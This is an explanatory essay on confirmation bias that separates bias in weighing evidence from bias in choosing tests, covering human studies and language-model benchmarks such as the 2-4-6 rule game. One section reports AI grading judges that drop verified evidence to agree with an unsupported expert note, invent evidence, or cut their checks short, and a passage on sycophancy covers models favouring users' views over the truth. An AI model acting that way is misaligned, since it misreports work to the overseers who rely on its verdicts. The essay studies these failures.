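# Confirmation bias in judging evidence and in choosing experiments: the difference and why it matters for autonomous AI agents

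## Hypotheses, tests and the two places where bias can enter

Confirmation bias is the tendency to handle evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, and researchers now look for it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Nickerson (1998) reviewed the psychological work in *Confirmation Bias* and used the term to cover the biased "seeking or interpreting of evidence".

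Confirmation bias covers two different faults. **Evidence-selection bias** is choosing tests or sources because they are likely to agree with the current hypothesis, instead of choosing more informative ones. **Evaluation bias** is giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves because of whether it supports a hypothesis already held. Someone who judges evidence fairly can still gather it poorly, and vice versa.

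In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguished between language models' confirmation bias in judging evidence and in choosing experiments. They argued that this distinction is critical for AI agents, which decide for themselves what to look at next. Their argument rests on older ideas about how an inquiry proceeds and what a piece of evidence is worth.

### The cycle of inquiry

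A doctor in an emergency department sees a patient who is short of breath. She forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the patient's heart failure (a heart too weak to pump as much blood as the body needs) has got worse. She chooses a test, observes the result and updates her confidence. If she is still unsure, she tries another test or another hypothesis. Otherwise she stops and treats the patient. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, draws on a 1995 paper by the psychologist Joshua Klayman to divide this process into generating hypotheses, testing them and evaluating them using the results. Stopping belongs with testing, since a doctor who stops has decided that no further test is worth running.

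Bias can enter when the doctor picks the test. Shortness of breath may come from heart failure or from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the two call for different tests. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 visits by patients with heart failure who came short of breath to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Before the doctor saw them, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of cases. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% of the others. When the note mentioned heart failure, they also ordered the blood test for it more often, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%.

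Patients with the note were apparently about as likely to have a clot as the rest, so testing them less often does not seem justified. Within 30 days, 1.2% of the patients with the note and 1.1% of the rest were diagnosed with a clot, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in the emergency department, doctors diagnosed a clot in only 0.08% of the visits with the note, against 0.23% of the others, so some diagnoses probably came late.

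Ly and colleagues call this anchoring, the excessive pull of an early piece of information. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that even an arbitrary number can act as an anchor, whereas confirmation bias works through a hypothesis that guides the search. They suggest looking for doctors who order tests that would support the favoured diagnosis and neglect those that would rule out its rivals. The emergency-department pattern looks much like this, but the evidence is observational. Patients who blame their heart may describe their symptoms differently from other patients, both to the nurse and to the doctor, and doctors can see things, such as swollen legs, that are missing from the records.

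Bias can also enter when the doctor reads the result. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, gave 102 physicians three patient cases. The opening information in each case favoured one of two competing diagnoses. The physicians then saw a series of cues that favoured neither, and rated which diagnosis each cue supported. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same cues in scrambled order, without a developing case to form an opinion about, and their ratings served as the unbiased baseline.

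Compared with that baseline, the physicians with a leading diagnosis read neutral cues as support for it, and the more strongly they believed it, the more they did this. In the third case, Kostopoulou and colleagues added cues against the initial diagnosis, and 56% of the physicians who had leaned towards that diagnosis stayed with it. Nobody in the study could ask for more information, so evidence-selection bias could not occur.

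### What a result is worth

To say that a doctor gave a cue too much weight, one needs a standard for the right weight. Probability theory supplies it.

The explanations that an inquirer is able to consider make up the **hypothesis space**. The doctor's might be

H = {heart failure: 0.6, clot: 0.3, pneumonia: 0.1}

where the numbers are her probabilities and add up to 1. An explanation that never occurs to her has, in effect, a probability of zero, and no result can raise it, because the rule for updating multiplies. Early experiments on concept learning, which McKenzie reviews, show how much hangs on this. Some capable, motivated people learned nothing over many trials with feedback. Others performed at chance until they thought of the right rule and almost perfectly from then on.

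Two hypotheses are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that heart failure and a clot each have a probability of 0.5, and that a certain test comes back positive in 10% of patients with heart failure and 50% of patients with a clot. (The percentages come from McKenzie, who attaches them to two species of imaginary creature. They describe no real medical test.) The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another:

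likelihood ratio = P(result | heart failure) / P(result | clot)

The vertical bar means "if this is true". A positive result has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 1/5, and so counts against heart failure. A negative result has a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 9/5, and counts in its favour. **Bayes' rule**, the standard rule for revising a probability, takes its simplest form when one writes beliefs as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

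"Prior" means before the result and "posterior" means after it. The doctor's prior odds are 1 to 1. Her posterior odds are 1 to 5 (a probability of 1/6) after a positive result and 9 to 5 (a probability of 9/14) after a negative one.

| Result | Probability of this result | Likelihood ratio | Belief in heart failure afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | 1/5 | 0.17 | 0.65 bits |
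| Negative | 0.7 | 9/5 | 0.64 | 0.94 bits |

The doctor's existing opinion belongs in this rule as the prior odds. In evaluation bias, it enters a second time, through the likelihood ratio. If she hopes to keep her diagnosis of heart failure and treats the positive result as though its ratio were 1/2, she ends at 0.33 instead of 0.17. Evidence-selection bias enters earlier, when her preference determines which likelihood ratios she will have available, even if she then does every multiplication correctly.

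A **diagnostic test** is one whose possible results have different probabilities under the rival hypotheses, so at least one result has a likelihood ratio other than 1. The test above is diagnostic. A question that 68% of one group and 72% of the other would answer with "yes" is barely diagnostic, because the likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 0.68/0.72, or about 0.94. Nickerson explains that nobody can tell whether an observation is diagnostic by considering only one hypothesis. If heart failure and a clot would make a patient breathless equally often, breathlessness doesn't help a doctor tell which of the two it is. But if she considers only heart failure, she may think the breathlessness supports her diagnosis.

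Before running a test the doctor does not know which result she will get, so she has to compare tests by what they promise on average. **Expected information gain** is the average reduction in uncertainty that a test promises before its result is known:

expected information gain = U(prior) − Σ P(result) × U(posterior after that result)

Here Σ means a sum over the possible results, and U measures uncertainty. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the usual measure, in bits, is U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, as does the doctor's even split. On average the test leaves her with 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.85 bits, so its expected information gain is about 0.15 bits. The expected gain from the question with the 68% and 72% answers is about 0.001 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. Someone with evidence-selection bias tends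 to prefer the less informative test because its answer is likely to be welcome.

One can compute this yardstick only after listing the hypotheses and giving each a probability. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that earlier work by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, which used expected information gain to pick informative tests, needs an explicit hypothesis space. A doctor with three candidate diagnoses can write one down, but someone working on an open-ended problem often cannot list the hypotheses in advance.

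One more result follows from the definitions, and it limits what a biased choice of tests can do. For any hypothesis H and any possible result D,

P(D) × P(H | D) = P(H and D)

and, since exactly one of the results must occur, adding these up over all of them gives

Σ P(D) × P(H | D) = Σ P(H and D) = P(H)

The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. In the example, 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The doctor may hope for a particular result, but if she updates correctly, she cannot expect any test to raise her confidence on average. If a test is likely to raise her confidence a little, it must also have a small chance of lowering it by much more.

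McKenzie uses the term confirmation bias only for habits that systematically leave people too confident in a hypothesis. By that standard, one-sided testing is inefficient but need not be biased, provided the tester allows for the one-sidedness when evaluating the result. Misreading the result can still create bias. The doctor who treats the positive result as though its ratio were 1/2 has an average posterior of 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.55. Over many such patients, her average confidence in heart failure rises above 0.5, although only half of them have it. Also, the average posterior is guaranteed to equal the prior only under the inquirer's own probabilities. If the doctor is wrong about how often the test comes back positive, or if the patient has a condition outside her hypothesis space, her average confidence can rise even if her arithmetic is correct.

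### From people to AI agents

When a language model diagnoses a patient from a complete chart that somebody else has compiled, any bias towards a favoured diagnosis lies in how the model weighs the items in the chart. If the model orders the tests itself, bias can also enter through its choice of tests. Each request determines what it reads next, and a poor early choice can leave the decisive result out of the chart.

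In the second arrangement the model works as an **agent**, meaning that it runs in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and decides what to do next. The software developer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where a tool may be a search engine or a program that executes code. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds a degree of autonomy and describes agents as systems that both perceive and act on their environment. The ability to act is what matters for confirmation bias, because the model's actions partly determine what evidence it sees.

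Jhaveri and colleagues state their distinction in their discussion of related work. They write that most earlier studies of confirmation bias in language models present a claim and check whether the model favours supporting arguments over contradicting ones. They call this "evaluative reasoning". Their own experiments adapt a number-rule game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In these experiments the model has to propose the tests itself, and the bias appears "not in how evidence is interpreted, but in how evidence is selected". They call the distinction critical for systems that must explore hypothesis spaces autonomously, and give AI-driven scientific discovery as the example.

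That last step is an assertion, because the experiments measure how models choose tests but not how they judge results. They therefore cannot show which fault does more damage to an agent. The paper also doesn't always distinguish the two faults. Its opening example combines them in a doctor who concentrates on the symptoms that fit a suspected diagnosis and also takes positive test results as confirmation.

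Psychologists had separated testing from evaluation decades earlier, as Klayman's paper and McKenzie's chapter show. The evidence suggests that being prone to one bias is only weakly linked to being prone to the other. Teovanović and Berthet, in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, gave 200 adults nine tasks that measured bias in searching for information, weighing evidence and remembering it. Scores on the tasks correlated at only 0.22 on average, and a model with three related but separate tendencies fitted the data better than a model with one. Some tasks measured individual differences rather unreliably, which lowers correlations, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

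Biased memory, the third tendency in that study, makes people more likely to recognise supporting evidence than opposing evidence as something they have seen before. It acts on evidence they have already seen, and the distinction between choosing and judging evidence does not depend on this tendency.

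## Bias in judging evidence already in hand

To detect evaluation bias, a researcher holds the evidence fixed and varies what the judge already believes, as Kostopoulou and colleagues did with their physicians. Bayes' rule lets one state the fault exactly. A fair judge multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a less fair judge multiplies them by

(likelihood ratio)ᵃ if the result supports the favoured hypothesis

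(likelihood ratio)ᵇ if the result opposes it

A judge is fair when a = b = 1 and underreacts to all evidence when a = b = 0.5. Evaluation bias is a gap between a and b, so it doesn't include this general underreaction, which psychologists call conservatism and which is the same whichever side the evidence favours. Suppose a judge with a favourite starts at even odds and sees two results, with ratios of 4 and 1/4. A fair judge ends at 4 × 1/4 = 1, back at even odds. A judge with a = 1 and b = 0.5 ends at 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of 0.67, although the two results cancel out.

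When b is larger than a, the judge gives opposing evidence too much weight because it opposes. This still fits the definition of evaluation bias, but it is the reverse of confirmation bias. Some language models show this reversed bias.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students. Half supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. The researchers swapped the results for half of the students so that neither method always came with the same conclusion.

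Both camps rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. Supporters approved of a method when the results showed deterrence, and other supporters criticized the same method when they didn't. The students also said they held their original positions more firmly, although everyone had read evidence on both sides. This second finding is weaker because it relies on the students' own estimates of how far their views had moved.

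The ratings look like plain evaluation bias, but some of the distrust could have been reasonable. A surprising result is itself a reason to suspect its source. Imagine a laboratory machine that tests whether a sample is pure. It works with a probability of 0.9 and is then always right. If it is broken, it answers at random. A chemist who is 99% sure that her sample is pure gets the answer "impure". The likelihood ratio is

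P("impure" | pure) / P("impure" | impure) = 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

Her confidence that the sample is pure should fall from 99% to 84%, and her confidence that the machine is broken should rise from 10% to 85%. A colleague who started out 50% sure that the sample is pure should now be 5% sure, and should still think there is a 10% chance that the machine is broken. The two now disagree sharply about the machine, but both gave its result the same weight, 1/19, and neither is biased.

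The chemist would go wrong if she then reasoned that a machine that is probably broken can be ignored, and put her belief back to 0.99. The ratio of 1/19 already allows for a broken machine, so she would be discounting the same answer twice. (She may fairly trust the machine less the next time she uses it.)

So a student who thought poorly of an unwelcome study could have been reasoning like the chemist. But sound doubt of this kind only makes a change of mind smaller, and the chemist still moved towards "impure". If the two camps in the death-penalty experiment had given each study the same weight, the studies would have moved them in the same direction, or not at all. To move apart, the camps would also have to disagree about how to read the studies, and that disagreement is hard to explain by a general preference for one method, because the experiment swapped the methods. If the students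 accurately reported how their views changed, doubt about the source is probably not the whole explanation.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered another defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People examine unwelcome evidence more closely, so they find more flaws in it and more alternative explanations for it. A supporter of the death penalty who reads that murder is more common in states that have it might notice that those states differ in other ways, such as how many people live in large cities. Once she has thought of this, she should give the study less weight than someone who hasn't. Kelly compared this with how scientists treat anomalies. They spend more effort on a result that conflicts with a good theory than on one that fits it, which seems a sensible use of time.

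On Kelly's argument, any fault lies in how a person searches for flaws rather than in how she weighs what she finds. Looking for flaws in a study is a way of gathering evidence about it, so someone who looks hard at one study and barely at another may still weigh everything she has found correctly. But she also knows that her search was one-sided. If half an hour with the unwelcome study turned up three problems, the welcome study probably has some too, and she should trust it a little less even before she finds them. If she doesn't, she is giving the welcome study more weight than it deserves, which is evaluation bias.

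### Language models reading fixed evidence

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models of the time for 30 cognitive biases. Jhaveri and colleagues class it as a test of evaluative reasoning. In its test for confirmation bias, the prompt casts the model as a manager with a proposal and lists only objections to it. In one version the manager has yet to decide, and in the other the decision is already made. The model then picks the share of the objections that are relevant. The score is the difference between the two shares divided by the larger one, so a model that called 60% of the objections relevant before the decision and 30% after it would score 0.5.

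GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 0.00 on average. A drop would have been hard to interpret anyway, because even a sound objection can matter less after a decision.

The same benchmark has a test for conservatism that comes closer to weighing both sides. The model reads three points in favour of option A and a conclusion that A is clearly better, then three points in favour of option B. Malberg and colleagues then swapped the options, so that only a consistent preference for whichever came first would count. GPT-4o scored 0.33. The test cannot show whether the preference comes from the stated conclusion or only from the order. Still, GPT-4o looked unbiased on one test with fixed evidence and biased on another, which is a reason not to rely much on any single score.

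Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at the steps that a model writes out before it answers. They split the process in two:

P(answer, reasoning | question, belief) = P(reasoning | question, belief) × P(answer | question, reasoning, belief)

The researchers measured the model's belief by the probabilities it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question when it answered without reasoning. They treated a belief as stronger when the probability was more concentrated on one option. In a detailed analysis of one small model, Mistral-7B, strong beliefs went with shorter reasoning that gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and more often supported the original answer. Because the model is producing arguments at this stage, the one-sidedness resembles a biased search more than a biased reading.

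A second experiment by Wan and colleagues does hold the evidence fixed. They gave one small model the reasoning of another, choosing cases where that reasoning contained enough information to settle the question and supported a different answer from the one the receiving model preferred. The receiving model adopted the supported answer in 38 to 51% of cases when its belief was strong and in 57 to 83% when its belief was weak, depending on the model and the set of questions.

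A fair judge would also show this pattern, which Wan and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. Suppose the borrowed reasoning deserves a likelihood ratio of 1/4. A model that is 90% confident in its answer has prior odds of 9 to 1 and should end at 9 to 4, keeping its answer. A model that is 60% confident has prior odds of 3 to 2 and should end at 3 to 8, switching. Both models gave the reasoning the same weight. Finding bias requires knowing how much weight the reasoning deserved, which can't be determined by counting how often a model switches.

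Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) avoided this difficulty in *DERELAB*, a benchmark in which the correct answer follows from the premises at every step. The model reads general rules that allow exceptions, such as that tools are generally made of titanium, and learns that a certain object is a tool. It should then conclude that the object is made of titanium. If it later learns that the object is an exception to the rule, it should withdraw that conclusion, and a strong prior does not justify keeping it. The objects have invented names, so the model cannot rely on remembered facts.

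Sadhu and colleagues picked out the steps at which a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next piece of information supported that answer with its accuracy when the information undermined it. These are some of the results for chains of rules like the one about titanium:

| Model | Correct after supporting information | Correct after opposing information | Gap in percentage points |
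|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1 |

They ran ten model configurations on these chains and on a second task, in which objects inherit properties from the classes they belong to. Of the 19 comparisons they could test statistically, 17 showed a significant gap. On the second task, the gap was smaller than on the chains for five configurations and larger for the other five. GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5-mini's almost disappeared, while Gemma-4-31B's rose from 9 points to 25.

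After each piece of information about the chains of rules, the model answered the main question, about the conclusion itself, and then classified the information as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or making no difference. GPT-5-mini recognised opposing information as weakening in 95% of cases but answered the main question correctly in only 20%. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the questions for six other models, Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising weakening fell from 97% to 26%, and most of the others got worse too. Much of the apparent understanding of the evidence may therefore have depended on answering the main question first. The gap between supporting and opposing information remained after the change of order, and it grew in most of the models.

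The gap may have a simpler explanation than attachment to a belief. After supporting information the right answer is still "yes", so a model that always said "yes", or merely repeated its last answer, would get every such case right and every opposing case wrong. One could check this by giving information in favour of "yes" to models that had answered "no", but Sadhu and colleagues left such cases out of the comparison. The results for Qwen3-32B also suggest a cause other than attachment, because the gap nearly disappeared with extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. Perhaps without it the model often failed to trace the new fact through the chain of rules and kept its earlier answer.

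### A measure that needs no known answers

DERELAB works because somebody can compute the right answer. For a forecast or a disputed policy question nobody can, at least not in time. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure for such cases, which uses the fact that a fair judge's average posterior equals the prior. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.)

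One asks a model for its belief on many questions, lets it reason or read evidence, and asks again. Then one fits a straight line to the changes:

posterior − prior = c + m × prior

The score is the slope m. If the model updates fairly, its prior doesn't predict which way its belief will move, and m is zero. A positive m means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to sink further, which *Martingale Score* calls belief entrenchment. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on one group of questions and ends at 0.8 on average, and starts at 0.3 on another group and ends at 0.2 on average. The changes, +0.1 and −0.1, differ by 0.2, and the priors differ by 0.4, so m is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

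The measure's great advantage is that it doesn't require knowing which beliefs were true. But a positive slope can have causes other than a biased reading of the evidence. One is that the model's initial beliefs were underconfident. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time, good evidence will predictably push the first group up and the second group down. Another possible cause is the search for evidence. If, before giving its posterior, the model consults mostly outside sources that support its view and takes them at face value, its beliefs will strengthen even if it reads each source correctly. So the score can reveal that a model's beliefs are moving suspiciously, but on its own it cannot separate evaluation bias from evidence-selection bias.

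### Too much weight on disagreement

Most of these experiments test for stubbornness. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both stubbornness and its opposite in the same models. They asked a model which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model, which they could make agree, disagree or offer no answer, and told it that the second model's accuracy was somewhere from 50 to 100%. The first model then gave its final answer.

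The researchers showed the model its first answer in half of the trials and hid it in the other half. They could still measure the model's initial confidence from the probabilities it had assigned to the two options. Hiding the first answer would be impossible with people, who remember what they said.

Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 12B most closely. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden happened by chance, because the model generates text partly at random. But seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it. The model had produced that answer from information it already had, so seeing it again should not have raised its confidence.

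Since the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, the researchers could calculate the right response to the advice. Take a model that is 75% confident and an adviser that is right 70% of the time. After agreement, the model's confidence should be

0.75 × 0.7 / (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.875

After disagreement, it should be

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.5625

In this example, even a fair judge's confidence changes more after disagreement (19 points) than after agreement (12.5 points). Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared each change in the models' confidence with the correct change, rather than only comparing falls with rises. By this measure, the models gave opposing advice markedly more weight than supporting advice (b was larger than a).

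A model can thus stick with its own answer too readily when nobody disputes it and abandon it too readily when somebody does. An average over many situations could hide both faults. "Language models show confirmation bias" is therefore too broad a claim about how they judge evidence, since the direction of the error depends on where the opposing evidence comes from. Several models in DERELAB ignored an opposing fact in the premises, while the models here gave too much weight to another party's disagreement.

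### Deferring to someone else

In research on language models, **sycophancy** is the tendency to favour the views a user has expressed over the truth. It can look just like evaluation bias, because in both cases the model gives too little weight to evidence that conflicts with a hypothesis. In evaluation bias the model already holds that hypothesis, whereas in sycophancy it comes from the user. Nobody can tell the two apart if the user and the model agree from the start, so a test has to make them disagree while holding the evidence fixed. A model attached to its own hypothesis will then keep it, while a sycophantic model will switch to the user's.

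Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, studied what they call input confirmation bias, in which the wording of a question implies an answer. For example, a user might ask which health risks science has shown the food additive MSG to cause, instead of asking whether science has shown that small doses are harmful. They write that the first wording makes a model more likely to dwell on the supposed harms and neglect the scientific consensus that MSG is safe. They found that such rewording substantially changed several models' accuracy. This bias can occur without the model having a hypothesis of its own, so it belongs with sycophancy. Some of it is also just following the user's request, and Kim and Torr accept that a one-sided answer is fine if the user really wants one side.

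The distinction matters most for language models that grade the work of other AI agents. Such a judge may have tools that let it open a database or run a program to check whether the work was done. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges with such tools. Each judge graded a piece of work normally, then graded it again with a short note claiming, without evidence, that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict.

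The judges often gathered decisive evidence and then disregarded it. Across the four judges and five sets of tasks, judges shown a false note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without it. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the work because the expert had failed it.

A panel of three language models, one of which was also among the judges under test, compared each judge's behaviour with and without the note and sorted the overturned verdicts into three kinds of failure:

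- **Over-trust**: the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note.
- **Hallucination**: the judge made up evidence, or a requirement that the task did not contain, to justify the reversal.
- **Under-investigation**: the judge searched less than before and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

Over-trust accounted for 67 to 75% of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude judges, made by Anthropic. Failures by the two open-weight judges, which are published for anyone to run, were more evenly spread across all three types.

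Brown and colleagues call all three failures confirmation bias, but they differ under the definitions used here. Under-investigation is a fault in gathering evidence, because the judge stops too soon. Hallucination adds evidence that doesn't exist. Over-trust comes closest to misjudging evidence in hand, but the judge had read the database correctly and had no prior hypothesis to favor. It gave too much weight to someone else's opinion, which is closer to sycophancy. It isn't clear that more checking would fix this. The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to defer when they had investigated longer, though this may only be because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

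Ignoring the note altogether would also be wrong, because an expert's verdict is evidence and the judge had no way of knowing that the expert was fictitious. The note should have counted for little against 200 rows that the judge had seen, but it could fairly count for more where the judge had found nothing conclusive. The note was sometimes true, because Brown and colleagues always made it contradict the judge's first verdict, which was sometimes wrong. In those cases the note led Claude Sonnet 4.6, their main judge, to correct itself 30% of the time. About a third of these corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time.

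## Bias in choosing which evidence to gather

A judge that skips a useful check has gathered too little evidence, however well it weighs what it has. People and AI agents skip checks for many reasons, including haste, cost and not thinking of them. Skipping a check is evidence-selection bias only when the reason is a preference for results that agree with the current hypothesis.

For tests that cost the same, one can write this preference as a score that the inquirer gives to each:

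score = G + λ × A

Here G is the test's expected information gain in bits, and A is the probability of the result that the current hypothesis predicts. The inquirer runs the test with the highest score. λ is zero for a fair inquirer and positive for one who likes agreement.

Suppose a woman knows that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. She thinks "rising by two each time" and "any rising numbers" are equally likely, and she hopes the rule is "rising by two". The triple 8-10-12 fits both rules, so testing it has G = 0 and A = 1. The triple 1-5-9 fits only "any rising numbers", so it has G = 1 and A = 0.5. If she is fair, she tests 1-5-9. With λ = 3, the scores are 3 for 8-10-12 and 2.5 for 1-5-9, so she tests 8-10-12 and learns nothing. With λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 1.5, so she still tests 1-5-9 and her preference for agreement does no harm.

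Testing 8-10-12 is a **positive test** of "rising by two" because the sequence should fit the rule if the hypothesis is true. Testing 1-5-9 is a **negative test** because that sequence should not fit. Positive tests can refute a guess that is broader than the hidden rule. But *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that when the guess is narrower than the rule, as it is here, only a negative test can refute it.

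Nobody can observe λ. Researchers mostly count positive and negative tests instead, which is easier but measures something slightly different.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The example comes from the experiment that began this line of research, reported in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by writing down their own triples of numbers, with a reason for each. After each triple, he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. If they were wrong, they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

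The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Wason chose it because 2-4-6 suggests many narrower rules, and anyone who tests only triples that fit a narrower rule will get a "yes" every time.

Of the 29 students, six got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Jhaveri and colleagues counted 21 who found it in the end. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and was told each time that the numbers fit the rule. She then announced that each number was two more than the last, and needed four more announcements to get the rule right.

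To measure how students tested their ideas, Wason compared each reason a student gave with the triple beside it and with every later triple. He divided the number of mismatches by the number of matches. Up to the first time students announced a rule, the ratio averaged 1.79 for the six whose rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose rule was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had no mismatches.

Wason's ratio is a looser measure than a count of negative tests. One of the successful six, a 25-year-old woman, wrote down nine triples, each of which fitted the reason she gave for it. Her reason for 8-10-12 was that the numbers were even and increased in twos, for 6-4-2 that they were even and decreased in twos, and for 1-17-23 that they ascended. Comparing each triple only with its own reason would therefore find no negative tests. But none of the seven triples after 8-10-12 fitted her reason for that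 one, so she scored higher on Wason's ratio for having moved on from it. That seems fair, since 6-4-2 looks like an attempt to find out whether the numbers had to rise.

The six also gathered more evidence, writing down an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for the 22. Stopping early may therefore explain some of the failures better than choosing the wrong triples does, although someone who keeps hearing "yes" is likely to be tempted to stop.

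Wason also considered that students may have assumed only one rule could fit 2-4-6, because they were familiar with puzzles in which a series of numbers has one correct continuation. Someone who assumes this sees no point in looking for another rule. This could explain a wrong first announcement, but it doesn't explain why nine students announced two or more wrong rules, because Wason had told them that their first rule was wrong. Even so, in more than half of the cases, the triple that followed a wrong announcement still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Students may have used some of these triples to test another feature, such as the order of the numbers.

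### Language models play the same game

In an informal pilot in early 2025, nicknamed Numberwang, eleven language models played a similar game with ten hidden rules. The average model found about one rule. Although the models were prompted to try to refute their own guesses, they often didn't, and some added exceptions to a failing guess instead of dropping it. In about a quarter of cases, the only problem was a badly formatted reply.

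Jhaveri and colleagues ran the game on a larger scale. Each episode starts with a triple that fits a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple to test and is told whether that triple fits. Unlike Wason's students, it cannot choose when to announce its answer, and it is never told whether a guess was right. The 80 test episodes use four groups of four rules. Each group has five starting triples that fit all four of its rules, and each rule takes a turn as the hidden one. For example, the triple (−9, 55, −71) fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

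A second language model turns each guess into a short program, which checks whether the next triple fits the guess. If it does, Jhaveri and colleagues call the test compatible, and otherwise incompatible. The **I:C ratio** is then

I:C = incompatible tests in all episodes / compatible tests in all episodes

counting only the tests before the first correct guess. Because each triple is compared with the latest guess alone, the models' ratios are not on the same scale as Wason's 1.79 and 0.24.

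The researchers tested eleven model settings, some of them with extended reasoning, or "thinking mode", switched on. These are results with the plain instructions:

| Model | Thinking mode | Found the rule | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 0.14 |
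| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73% | 0.66 |

In every setting, models ran more positive tests than negative ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro ran only about two negative tests for every three positive ones. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that models tended to discover the rule more often in settings with a higher I:C ratio, both among thinking models and among the others. Their analysis includes runs with two additional prompts they designed to reduce the bias.

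The Qwen3 results cast doubt on the idea that the models fail because they don't try to refute themselves. Turning on thinking mode raised success at all three sizes, yet the I:C ratio fell each time, from 0.50 to 0.14 at the largest size. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that reduced confirmation bias did not drive these gains. Thinking may have helped the models come up with better rules or make better use of each answer, but the ratio cannot show which.

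GPT-4o found the rule in nine of its 80 episodes, and in all nine its first guess was right, before it had tested anything. Its 11% success rate therefore measures how often its first guess happened to match the researchers' rule, since testing never led it to the answer.

The ratio pools tests from all episodes. An unsolved episode contributes 45 tests and a solved one usually far fewer, so the ratio mostly describes failures. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, roughly 2,100 of about 2,500 tests came from episodes it never solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ratio in the episodes it solved (0.85) than in those it didn't (0.56), as one would expect if negative tests help. The opposite held for Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, with 0.13 in solved episodes and 0.19 in unsolved ones.

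A high I:C ratio doesn't always mean good testing either. If the guess is "all three numbers end in 1", a program that proposed triples at random would propose ones that don't fit it 999 times in 1,000 on average, for a ratio of 999, without using the guess at all. The ratio measures how often a model proposes triples that don't fit its guess, but it cannot show whether the model passed over a better test to seek agreement with that guess.

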